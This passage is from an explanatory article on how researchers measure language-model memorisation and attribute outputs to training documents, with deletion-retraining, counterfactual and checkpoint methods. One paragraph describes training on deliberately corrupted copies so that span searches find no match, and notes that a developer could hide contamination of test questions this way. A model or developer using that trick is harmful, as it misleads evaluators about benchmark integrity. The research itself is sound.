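| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 53 (41.4%) | 27 (8.6%) | 15 (0.8%) | 18 (1.7%) | 27 (9.0%) |

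When the prompt was a natural sentence, the longest match in the output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when the prompt was training text. For outputs of 256 tokens and corpora of these sizes, the rough calculation gives a chance level of 14 to 17 tokens at three bits per token. The matches after natural sentences therefore look much like chance, although they would look too long at four bits per token. Barmina and colleagues estimated the chance level from the prompt sentences, whose longest matches averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens and never exceeded 49. This estimate is probably too low for the outputs, because the prompts were much shorter and the researchers had already discarded those that matched in full.

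The contrast was sharper for outputs of at least 50 tokens that appeared in full in the corpus. These made up at most 0.03% of outputs after natural sentences, and between 0.14% and 0.52% after training text. Without a minimum length, the count also included outputs such as "Thank you!".

When the prompt came from training text, 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained a long match, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document that supplied the prompt. The researchers conclude that most of the long matches came from other documents.

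The models often reproduced as much training text without a prompt as under attack. PropMe expresses this as a propensity score, which divides the amount reproduced without an attack by the sum of the amounts with and without one. A score of 0.5 means the two amounts are equal. For matches of at least 50 tokens, OLMo 3 scored 0.82 with no prompt, while all the scores for natural sentences were between 0.03 and 0.22. DFM Decoder's score on Common Pile is low because the model mostly writes Danish without a prompt.

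Most of the long unprompted matches were boilerplate. In a sample of Comma's outputs chosen to favour the longest matches, 94 had a match of at least 50 tokens. Of these, 47 were code and 50 contained a licence or copyright notice; some were both. For OLMo 3, 72 out of 100 were code. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. The openings of these long matches often appeared dozens of times in the corpus.

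Boilerplate doesn't explain all the matches. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, and 5.1% of its outputs under attack, the longest match had at least 50 tokens and began with a 50-token run that occurs only once in Common Pile. Such matches are unlikely to be coincidental unless the text follows a template. But the count includes only exact copies, so a run counted once may have near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus.

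### Separating common text from memorised text

A control group gives a rate, but people usually want to know about one passage. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the trained model and a sample of its training data. They split a passage into an opening p and a continuation s, and count the passage as memorised if it meets two conditions:

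P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model assigns to a continuation s after its own opening p. P(s) is the average probability that it assigns to s after openings drawn at random from the training data, 5,000 of them in the main experiments. If a continuation has a probability of 0.2 after its own opening and an average of 0.0001 after the random ones, the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is 2,000. A common name such as "United States of America" is fairly likely after many openings, so its ratio is low.

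The first condition removes passages that the model would hardly ever produce. The researchers set m at 0.01 for four-token continuations and 0.0001 for 50-token ones. For each model, they set n to the average ratio for continuations known to be easy to predict.

They applied the test to two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. The highest figures were for names of four tokens. In a set of 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. So a passage that occurs only once in a corpus does not necessarily have a distinctive continuation.

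Tiwari and colleagues checked the metric against counterfactual memorisation, which requires retraining the model without the passage. Using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 50 passages ending in names, they found a correlation of 0.71. This is encouraging, but the model and sample are small, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. They also removed only the exact pairing of each opening and name, so the training data still contained every other mention of the names.

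A more basic weakness of the ratio is that comparing against random openings shows whether a continuation is common in general, but not whether it is easy to guess from its own opening. Almost any model will continue "1, 2, 3, 4" with "5, 6, 7, 8" but will rarely write that after a random opening. The ratio is then very large, so the sequence can be mistaken for memorised text even though the model only had to count. The ratio can also understate memorisation, because learning a passage can make its continuation more likely after unrelated openings. The researchers suggest that this is why their scores level off for the most strongly memorised passages.

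Tiwari and colleagues conclude that models could have produced the failing passages without training on them specifically. They did not retrain the large models to test this, and their choice of n does not guarantee any particular error rate. The metric seems most useful for ranking passages and setting aside stock phrases and popular names.

### Length, rarity and controls

Longer and rarer matches are stronger evidence because length and rarity both add bits. A name with a probability of one in a trillion carries about 40 bits, about the same as 13 ordinary tokens at three bits each. A match with the whole sentence about the ferry to Tarn Holm would therefore be stronger evidence than a match with 15 everyday words, unless the user had already typed the name.

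A match that carries enough bits of information rules out coincidence, but even a 500-token match could come from a shared source or a template.

A control can turn a single match into a test with a known error rate. Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability that the model gives to the passage, do the same for a set of comparable unseen passages, and combine the results:

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

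With 5,000 controls, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. The p-value is valid only if the controls resemble the passage in everything except having been in the training data, and for many texts no such controls exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so researchers have to compare his stories with other people's mysteries.

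The absence of a match is only weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, with a recent book by the same author as the control. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel were more probable than any comparable passage in the newer book, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. But only 12.3% of the novel was probable enough to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, even when the model received the preceding 50 tokens. A search of the model's outputs would almost never find the rest.

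## Does a model still produce a passage after the matching text is removed from training?

Comparing a model's output with unseen text shows how much overlap to expect by chance. Researchers can test more directly whether the matching text caused the output by deleting that text from the training data, training a new model on the rest, and checking whether it still writes the passage. In the main experiment of this kind, the new models still completed about 40% of the passages after researchers deleted every exact copy, and about 1% after they deleted all text that shared a run of five tokens with any of the passages. The result therefore depends heavily on how researchers define a copy.

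### Deleting the matches and retraining

Ken Liu and colleagues ran this experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. (Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, is a different researcher.) They used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in four sizes from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

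The researchers then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25 under greedy decoding. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813.

The researchers deleted these passages by sliding a 50-token window across the training data and removing its contents whenever they matched a passage on the list. The weakest rule required all 50 tokens to match, while the stronger rules required only a shared run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test. The table shows how many passages each original model completed, and what share of them the new model still completed under each rule.

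| Parameters | Passages | 50 tokens match | 20-token run | 10-token run | 5-token run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Passages twice as long gave similar results. With 100-token passages, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed 43% after exact deletion. (Another table in the paper gives 40% for these passages, but it repeats the whole row for 50-token passages, apparently by mistake.)

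Exact deletion removed only about 0.05% of the training data, or 17 million tokens, which is about two copies of each passage on the 1.6-billion-parameter model's list. Two copies seems too few for a model to memorise 25 tokens, given how little Huang and colleagues' models could reproduce after seeing a passage once. This suggests that the models learned many of the passages partly from variants that exact deletion left in place.

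### What the new models could still write

Many of the passages that the models completed after exact deletion came from website templates. One, from a genealogy site, was a list of questions about "the Irish McSweeney family", such as where it came from and what its coat of arms was. The site uses the same questions for other surnames, so a model can still learn the wording from those pages after the McSweeney passage is deleted. Only the surname varies, and the prompt already contains it.

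Others were well-known texts, such as the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The training data still contained one version that left out the words "speedy and public", and another that had them but lacked a comma and a capital letter. An exact search misses both, although a reader would call them copies.

Liu and colleagues randomly chose six passages that the new models could still complete and searched the corpus for near-duplicates, meaning text that differed by fewer than 20 token edits (insertions, deletions or replacements). They found near-duplicates of all six. They also report no case of "creative generalization", meaning a completion that went beyond nearby texts and recognisable patterns. They checked only six passages because the search takes a lot of compute, and six is too few to estimate what share of the 40% came from near-duplicates.

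As the deletion rule became stricter, fewer of the passages the model completed were quotations and more were patterns. After the researchers deleted all training text that shared a 20-token run with a passage, the model still completed the clause that makes the Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land". With the 10-token rule, many of the completed passages came from a site that prints the title of a presentation twice, so the model only had to copy the title from its prompt. With the 5-token rule, most were lists such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a run of dates.

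Under the 5-token rule, the model also still produced a list of American presidents. Given the terms of Washington and Adams, it continued with Jefferson (1801–1809) and Madison (1809–1817). The model couldn't have produced these names and dates by counting, so it probably learned them from texts with different wording that the rule didn't remove.

### Separating patterns from memorised text

Liu and colleagues used three checks to estimate how many of the remaining passages were predictable patterns. They tested whether GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had trained on other data, also completed the passages, and did the same with a model they had trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. They also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro some labelled examples and asked it to judge whether each completion was a simple pattern. All three measures rose as the deletion rule became stricter, which agrees with what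 they saw when they read the passages.

The checks that use other models have a weakness, because different collections of web pages contain many of the same texts. In one of the examples for Gemini, the original model, the retrained model and GPT-2 XL all correctly completed a well-known internet joke that begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy". The researchers still labelled it as not being a pattern, and they were surely right, since nobody could guess those misspellings. When models trained on different data agree, the text doesn't depend on one particular dataset, but it may still be memorised. The researchers acknowledge that none of their measures perfectly separates patterns from memorised text.

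Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen text, which they used for Wikipedia passages, doesn't have this weakness. They also used it to test a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model write a chosen text and treats success as a sign of memorisation. The method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Success with this method is therefore not enough to show memorisation.

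The equivalent in the deletion experiment would be to give the retrained model newly written lists and tables. If it completed these as often as the ones from the training data, the completions would not be evidence of memory. This test would work well for counting and alphabets, but it would be harder to apply to the Sixth Amendment because there are no unseen constitutional amendments of similar age and fame.

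### What the lost passages show

After exact deletion, the new models failed to complete about 60% of the passages. Some of these failures may be due to chance, so the models may not have needed the exact copies for all of these passages.

The passages were on the list because one model had completed them. A second model trained on the same data with a new random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training text) would probably fail to complete some of them and would complete other passages instead. Liu and colleagues did not train such a model, so their study doesn't show how many of the listed passages a retrained model would fail to complete even with no text removed.

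The 1.6-billion-parameter model was trained five times on the data with the exact copies removed. Each run completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the passages, but the set of completed passages changed from run to run. The first run completed 60,742 passages, and the second completed only 82% of those. All five runs completed the same 34,185 passages, or 22.6% of the original list.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the missing control. If the original model's completions changed from run to run at the same rate, retraining on unchanged data would lose about 18% of the list. Deletion would then account for about 42 of the 60 percentage points. This is only a guess, because the passages on the original list may be more or less firmly memorised than those that remained after deletion.

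Chance matters even more when judging a single passage. Both runs used the same data, but the second completed about 15% of the passages that the first failed to complete. Someone who retrained once and found that the model no longer produced the ferry sentence could get the opposite result by retraining again.

The test is also strict, because one wrong token counts as a failure. After exact deletion, the 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced 40% of the passages perfectly and another 14% with at most five edits, so it mostly reproduced nearly a quarter of the passages counted as failures. Allowing up to 20 edits raises the total to 76%, but that figure is not very informative, since the model had to supply only 25 tokens.

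The 5-token rule deleted about 31% of all the training data, because many ordinary phrases share five tokens with something on the list. A model trained on the rest is trained without much general English as well as without the target passages, which may explain part of the fall to 1%. Deleting the same amount of unrelated text would be a useful comparison.

The 20-token rule gives the clearest evidence. It removed only 0.6% of the training data, but the model trained on the rest completed just 8% of the passages. Variation between runs is far too small to explain that. Most of the original model's completions must have depended on text that shared a long run of words with the passage. A search that allowed for near-copies would have found the right group of documents in most cases, though it could not have shown which of them the completion depended on.

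### A replication with more training data

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with OLMo-2-1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo. They picked 1,000 passages that a partly trained version of the model could complete, again giving it 25 tokens and checking the next 25. They then retrained the model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, substituting other text for every training sequence that contained one of the passages.

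The new model still completed 74.4% of the passages, though an appendix gives only "above 60%". One possible reason this is higher than Liu and colleagues' figure is that the model saw six times as much text as their models, which may have included more near-copies. The choice of passages may also matter, since Bordt and Pawelczyk say that many of those they found were software licences and other boilerplate. Removing the 1,000 passages meant replacing 1.1 billion tokens. The number is that large partly because they replaced whole training sequences, but it also suggests that some of the passages were very common.

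Both studies tested only the openings of documents, where web pages tend to have titles, menus and standard notices. So neither 40% nor 74% is a general rate for memorised text. A paragraph from the middle of a little-known novel would probably have fewer near-copies, and deleting it would probably have a larger effect.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also followed the original model through its training. It completed the most passages at the point where they had been selected, and fewer before and after. Nothing had been deleted from this model's data, which shows that some losses come from how the passages were chosen. This comparison does not replace a run with a new seed, because the original and retrained models read their data in the same order. The researchers also ran nine other experiments in the same training run, and their method for detecting interference between experiments was not suitable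 for this one. All ten experiments together changed only 1.8% of the data, so interference is probably not a serious problem.

### When two texts count as the same

Near-duplicates in the training data can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. If they search for a passage and find no exact copy, they may conclude that the model was never trained on any version of it. If they find one exact copy, they may name that document as the source, although the model learned the passage mostly from variants. If they delete the exact copies and the model still produces the passage, they may conclude that it was easy to predict.

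These mistakes are likely because near-copies are common. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) examined sequences that occur more than once in the Pile and found that almost 30% also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. 10% of the sequences had as many near-copies as exact copies, so counting only exact copies would miss half of their occurrences.

Developers often remove repeated text before training, but their programs usually look for shared runs of 50 tokens or more. Suppose two versions of a 100-token passage differ by one token in each block of 25. The longest run they share is then at most 48 tokens, so the program keeps both versions, although 96% of their tokens are the same.

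In a later version of their study, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026, Shilov and de Montjoye report that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) puts the contribution at 60% to 80% when a tenth of the text has changed. The paper also found that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. That fits the deletion experiment, because deleting text with a shared 20-token run would have had much less effect if paraphrases had been the main source.

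Cooper and colleagues (2026) think that near-copies should simply count as training data. They choose a measure of difference d and a tolerance ε, and treat a passage s as part of the training data if the corpus contains any sequence y of the same length for which:

d(y, s) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, only exact copies count. A larger ε also counts near-copies, so the Sixth Amendment is still in the training data after its exact copies are deleted, and a model that completes it has memorised it in the ordinary sense. Cooper and colleagues list Liu and colleagues' paper among works that treat such completions as a reason to doubt that word-for-word reproduction is evidence of memorisation. They think this is a mistake, because a model that reproduces a near-copy has still memorised something it was trained on.

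The two groups agree on most of the facts. Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in every case they searched, and also conclude that counting shared runs of tokens is a poor way to define what is in a training set. The completions are poor evidence that the exact string was in the corpus, but once predictable patterns are ruled out, they are fairly good evidence that some version of it was.

Choosing ε is still difficult. Two copies of the ferry timetable with different punctuation may differ by six tokens, while timetables for two different islands may differ only in the name and the hour. A tolerance wide enough to include both copies would also include the timetable for the wrong island. Liu and colleagues argue in their conference slides that the definition should match the consequences people care about. A publisher worried about a model reproducing her book would want near-copies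 to count, while a website owner asking whether his own page made a difference needs a test that leaves everyone else's copies in place.

The publisher would also have to consider copies of the text outside the book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* notes that Meta's Llama models were known to have trained on Books3, a collection of books, but that it was not possible to tell where they had learned a given sequence. Other collections and quotations on web pages may have contained it too. Deleting Books3 and retraining would leave any such copies in the training data.

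This matters for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data. Researchers usually treat a model retrained without the data as the ideal result. Liu and colleagues retrained models this way, and the models still produced many of the deleted passages. So even a developer who honours a deletion request by retraining without the document can't promise that the model will stop producing the document's text.

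### When the training data has no matching span

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding text that a span search would not match. They started with short texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as part of a recent newspaper article and a company blog post. They made many copies of each text, corrupting different parts in different copies. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, but the copies together contained enough information to reconstruct it.

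They then fine-tuned existing models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these copies, meaning they trained the models further on this small set of texts. Many of the models could then continue the original text from its opening almost or entirely word for word, although they had never been trained on a clean copy. Some kinds of alteration worked much better than others, and larger models generally did better.

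The researchers designed these copies to avoid detection, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary web pages, but they point out that excerpts and careless transcriptions alter text in similar ways. The risk is more obvious when someone has a reason to hide the overlap. For example, a developer could train a model on altered test questions and then truthfully report that a search had found no long matches.

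Failing to find a match doesn't show that the training data played no part. A deletion test based on the same search would fail too, because it would leave all the altered copies in place. The retrained model would still write the text, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the text was predictable. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem because it tests the effect of all the added data at once, whether or not any of it matches.

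## How is the effect of one document measured, and how do copies hide it?

Deleting every text that matches a passage can show that those texts mattered together, but the ferry company may want to know whether its own page mattered. Researchers have measured the effect of single documents, for millions of documents at once, by comparing small models trained with and without each one. Copies make the results hard to interpret, because a page the model learned nothing from and a page with twenty copies elsewhere can both have a measured effect close to zero.

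### Many models, each with part of the corpus

The simplest comparison is to train one model on the whole corpus and another on everything except one document. The difference between the two models' behaviour is that document's leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for two million documents would take two million additional models, and variation between training runs would make each result unreliable.

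Zhang and colleagues got around both problems by training each model on a random subset of the corpus. Their formula for the counterfactual memorisation of a document x is:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the documents, A(S) is a model trained on it, and M is how well that model predicts x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. Zhang and colleagues measured M as the share of tokens in x that the model ranks as most probable given the correct preceding text.

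One set of models is enough to score all the documents, since every document is in some of the training subsets and missing from the others. Suppose two of eight models were trained on the ferry company's page. If those two predict 92% of its tokens correctly on average and the other six predict 60%, the page's score is 0.32. To score a recipe, researchers regroup the same eight models by whether they were trained on the recipe. The two groups also differ in which other documents they were trained on, but these differences are random and average out if there are enough models.

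The study used 400 models for each of three datasets: news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. The researchers took about 2.1 million documents from each dataset and trained every model on a random quarter of them, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. The models were small, each with 112 million parameters, and went through their data 60 times.

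Leaving out a document therefore removed 60 exposures to it. Large models are usually trained on a document once or a few times, unless it has copies. The repeated exposure helps explain how a single document could have a large effect in these experiments, even though Huang and colleagues' models could reproduce so little after one exposure.

### Which documents score high

Among the news articles that Zhang and colleagues print as examples, a notice from the American Jewish Congress, written entirely in capital letters, has the highest score, 0.65. This means that models trained on the notice correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. A soup recipe laid out as a list scored 0.58, and a report about the suspension of a Texas student scored 0.28. Two automated articles about stock options, which differ mainly in the company and the figures, scored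 0.036 each. Wikipedia entries with a fixed form, such as those for small communities in Virginia, also scored low.

A high score means that the document contains something the models could hardly have learned elsewhere in their data. It doesn't mean that a model will write the document when someone asks it a question, because the test gives the model the correct preceding text for every token.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the document may be so easy that models predict it well without having seen it, or so difficult that even the models trained on it fail to learn it. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and colleagues also add the two accuracies together. The total is high for easy text and low for difficult text. It is also high for copied text, so neither figure can distinguish a predictable passage from one that every model has memorised from a different page.

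Zhang and colleagues found that about 38,000 of the 2.01 million news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (the correlation was −0.39). In tests that look for training text in a model's output, more copies instead lead to more memorisation. Zhang and colleagues intended this difference, because they wanted a measure that would ignore common knowledge and templates and pick out rare text that a model had learned from one place.

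They also tried a version of the web dataset that other researchers had filtered to remove near-duplicates. This hardly changed the distribution of scores. The filter had removed only about 3% of the documents, and many template pages remained, such as placeholder profiles for former school pupils that differed in little more than the pupil's and school's names. These pages scored about 0.03.

### Tracing a text to a document

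The same models can show how one document affects the prediction of a different text. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

Here x is the training document and x′ is the other text, which may come from a test set or a model's output. Counterfactual memorisation is the special case in which x′ is x.

Most of the news articles in the test set received almost no influence from any single training document. The exceptions usually had a very similar article in the training data. One test article was identical to a training article except that its web address began with "http" instead of "https", and the influence was 0.378. The influence was 0.12 for two sites' nearly identical reports about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, and 0.067 for two slightly different reports of an ice hockey match. It was 0.036 for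 two articles about the same turkey meat recall, one much more detailed than the other. Below 0.02, the researchers could see no connection between the paired texts.

For these articles, span matching and retraining point to the same sources, since the strongest influences came from documents that shared long passages with the test article. The methods give different results for templates. Zhang and colleagues found pairs of template texts that were very similar but had low influence, which they attribute to many other training documents sharing the effect. A search would find a long match in each of those documents, although no single document made much difference.

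The researchers also applied the measure to 24,576 news articles written by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same news collection. The strongest influences were only about half as large as those on the test articles, partly because the released articles were too few to include ones related to most of the memorised documents, and partly because the study covered only part of Grover's training data.

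This experiment measured whether a document helped the small models predict text that Grover had written. It shows that the document was a useful source for that text, but it does not show whether Grover used it, because the experiment did not remove anything from Grover's training data. Tracing Grover's own output would require retraining many copies of Grover.

### When any copy would be enough

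A simple calculation shows how quickly copies hide a document's effect. Suppose k pages contain the ferry sentence, and a model always writes it if trained on at least one of them and never otherwise. The full effect of the text is then 1.

If k pages contain the sentence and k is 2 or more, researchers can leave out the company's page and the model still writes the sentence, because another copy remains. The leave-one-out effect is therefore zero for every copy, including this one. If they remove all k pages, the effect is 1. Dividing that effect equally would credit each page with 1/k.

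Random subsets give a different answer. Models trained on the company's page always write the sentence. Models trained without it write the sentence unless all the other k − 1 copies are missing too. When each subset contains a quarter of the data, any given copy is missing with probability 0.75, so the expected score is:

1 − (1 − 0.75^(k−1)) = 0.75^(k−1)

With subsets of half the data, 0.5 replaces 0.75.

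| Copies | Leave one out | Remove all | Equal split | Quarter subsets | Half subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

These numbers all describe the same models and the same page. With ten copies, the quarter-subset score of 0.08 is still above the stock options articles' scores, but it could easily be mistaken for the score of a page with little distinctive content.

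The size of the subsets matters even more when a model needs several copies. In the earlier case of two hundred copies, any fifty of which are enough, the company's page makes a difference only in a subset that contains exactly 49 of the other 199. A random quarter of the data contains about 50 of them on average, so it contains exactly 49 fairly often, and the expected score is about 0.065. A random half contains about 100 on average and almost never as few as 49, so the expected score is practically zero. Researchers who chose different subset sizes could therefore disagree about whether the page had any effect, even if none of them had made a mistake.

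Span matching can use an index of the corpus to count all two hundred exact copies in milliseconds, but it cannot rank them because they all match the output equally well. Leave-one-out cannot rank them either, and it does not reveal that they exist. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the general problem by dividing a training example's contribution into unique information and information shared with other examples. Leaving out the example removes only the unique part.

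### An experiment with planted copies

The calculation assumes that a model has either learned a sentence or not. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured what happens in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on question-answer pairs. A thousand of the pairs were unique. Another hundred questions each appeared five times, once with the original answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced by a random token.

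They trained 1,000 models on random halves of these 1,500 pairs and calculated the influence of every pair on every other. They measured how well a model predicted a pair by its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. Training on a unique pair lowered a model's loss on that pair by 1.41 on average. For pairs with near-duplicates, the reduction was 0.495, about a third as much.

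Yet a model trained on all the pairs reproduced the duplicated answers much better than the unique ones. The researchers compared the generated and original answers using BLEU, which measures shared short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.07 for unique pairs and 0.36 for pairs with near-duplicates. One duplicated answer said that a fish wholesaler named Lee Lantz invented the name "Chilean sea bass". The model got his name and the date wrong but repeated word for word the sentence about making the fish attractive to the American market. Using the counterfactual score to predict which answers were likely to leak would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

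The effect fell to 35% of its original size, a smaller drop than the calculation predicts. If any one of the five versions had been enough, a version would have mattered only when the other four were all missing, which happens in one case in sixteen, so about 6% of the effect would have remained. One version was apparently not enough, and each additional version helped. Part of the remaining effect may also come from the replaced token, which a model could learn only from the version that contained it.

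Meeus and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of every training example on a text, not only the text's influence on itself. In the duplicated case they plot, the five strongest influences came from the pair itself and its four near-duplicates. For unique pairs, the strongest influence was on average 9.1 times the second strongest, compared with 1.3 times for duplicated pairs. A ratio close to 1 therefore means that copies may be hiding an effect. The researchers used this ratio to find unplanned near-duplicates in a well-known collection of small photographs. With hundreds of copies, though, each influence may be too small to distinguish from noise.

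### Dividing the effect between copies

One remedy is to remove copies as a group. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses this as the standard of comparison, defining the effect of a set of training examples as the change in the model's loss when the whole set is missing. Choosing the set is difficult because a corpus of 2.1 million documents contains more than two trillion pairs, and far more groups of ten.

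Many methods avoid this search by scoring each document separately and taking those with the highest scores. This works only if the separate effects sum to the effect of removing the documents together. In the ferry example with four copies, the quarter-subset scores sum to 1.69, although removing all four changes the result by only 1. With ten copies, the scores sum to 0.75. Separate scores can overstate or understate the combined effect of near-duplicates, depending on the method. Span matching is useful because it can identify a candidate group to remove together, as Ken Liu and colleagues' deletion rules did.

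Removing a group of documents shows their combined effect. Researchers can divide that effect among the documents using Shapley values, which come from game theory. When documents are added to the training data one at a time in a random order, each gets credit for the change that occurs when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If any one copy of the ferry sentence is enough to produce the full effect, only the first copy added gets credit. Each of k copies is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k of the full effect.

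Shapley values are closely related to the scores from random subsets. If each subset contains a fraction r of the data, the expected score for one of k copies is (1 − r)^(k−1). When r is close to 1, this is the leave-one-out effect, which measures whether the page was necessary given everything else. When r is close to 0, the other copies are nearly always missing, so the score measures whether the page is sufficient without them. Averaging the expected score over all values of r between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value, 1/k. Zhang and colleagues used subsets containing a quarter of the data, so their r was 0.25.

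Exact copies are interchangeable, so researchers could work out each copy's share of the effect from a few experiments with different numbers of copies. Because near-copies are not interchangeable, researchers would have to test different combinations of them. Twenty near-copies have about a million possible combinations, each of which requires a trained model. Researchers can test a sample of the combinations instead, but this makes the estimates noisier.

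The shares also depend on what counts as one source. Suppose a travel site publishes the ferry sentence on 150 pages and fifty other sites publish it once each. The travel site gets three quarters of the credit if each page is a source, but only 1/51 if each site is. Anyone who wants to pay publishers for their influence on a model has to choose between these, and paying by the page would reward sites for repeating themselves. Deleting only one page with a Shapley value of 1/200 might change nothing, so the value doesn't mean that the page is responsible for a 0.5% change in the output.

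Lawyers use a different test for overdetermined harm, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A factor passes if it belongs to some set of factors that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. If producing the output takes fifty copies, and any fifty will do, the company's page and 49 others form such a set, so the page passes even though its leave-one-out effect is zero. A page about gardening fails, because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

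The test agrees better than leave-one-out with the view that all the copies helped, but it gives only a yes or no, and all two hundred copies pass. It may also be too generous, because a copy that the model was trained on after it had already learned the sentence would pass too. The easiest version to carry out is to delete every copy except one and retrain. If the model still writes the sentence, but doesn't when that last copy is also deleted, then that copy was sufficient given the rest of the corpus. If the model doesn't write the sentence with one copy left, that copy could still be one of the fifty that were needed.

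### Comparing checkpoints of one model

These tests are impractical for a large model if they require hundreds of training runs. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses difference-in-differences, a method from economics, and needs only one run. The method relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training.

A model reads its training data in batches, so a checkpoint from before a given batch can be compared with one from after it. The later checkpoint usually predicts the batch better, but part of the improvement comes from learning more about language in general. The researchers estimate that part using held-out passages, which the model never reads.

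For example, suppose the passages in a batch carry an average of 100 bits of surprise before the model reads them and 80 bits afterwards, a gain of 20. Over the same period, the held-out passages go from 104 bits to 94, a gain of 10. The estimate is:

(100 − 80) − (104 − 94) = 10 bits

Training on the batch therefore made its passages about a thousand times (2^10) as probable on average. Comparing only the final figures, 80 and 94, would have given 14 bits instead of 10, because the batch was slightly easier to predict before training.

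The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that the model would have improved as much on the passages in the batch as on the held-out ones if it had not been trained on the batch. The second is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. The public checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so they treated all the data a model trained on between two checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group, plus 2,000 held-out sequences. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the smallest model retained nothing measurable. The effect of a group faded after the model had trained on it and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups no longer had a statistically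 significant effect, and the most recent groups had the strongest effects.

This estimate is for the actual model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' score averages over models that differ in their data and starting weights. But the estimate applies only to groups of passages. If one passage in a sample of 100 gains 30 bits and the others gain nothing, the average is 0.3 bits, which is easy to miss, so a group with no measurable effect may still contain a memorised document.

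Copies also complicate this measurement, and Lesci and colleagues used models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. If a model reads one copy of the ferry sentence at step 10,000 and another at step 50,000, the first may teach it the whole sentence. The second then brings no further gain and appears to have had no effect. As with the house that burned down before the second fire arrived, it may be correct to credit the first copy. But if the first copy teaches only part of the sentence and the second teaches the rest, a measurement at the end of training would wrongly attribute both gains to the first copy, because the held-out passages have no later copies to improve them and the trends are no longer parallel.

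### Two models trained on opposite halves

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, reduce the number of models to two. They study fine-tuning on private records, such as medical cases and job applications. They divide the records at random into two halves, train one model on each half in the same way, and compare how probable each model finds a text x from the first half:

TRA(x) = average over the tokens of x of [log p₁(token) − log p₂(token)]

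Here p₁ is the probability from the model that saw x, p₂ is the probability from the model that didn't, and TRA stands for target reference advantage. Both models can learn anything that the two halves have in common, such as how to write a diagnosis, so the effect of this shared material cancels out. The effect of a patient's identifier that occurs in only one half remains.

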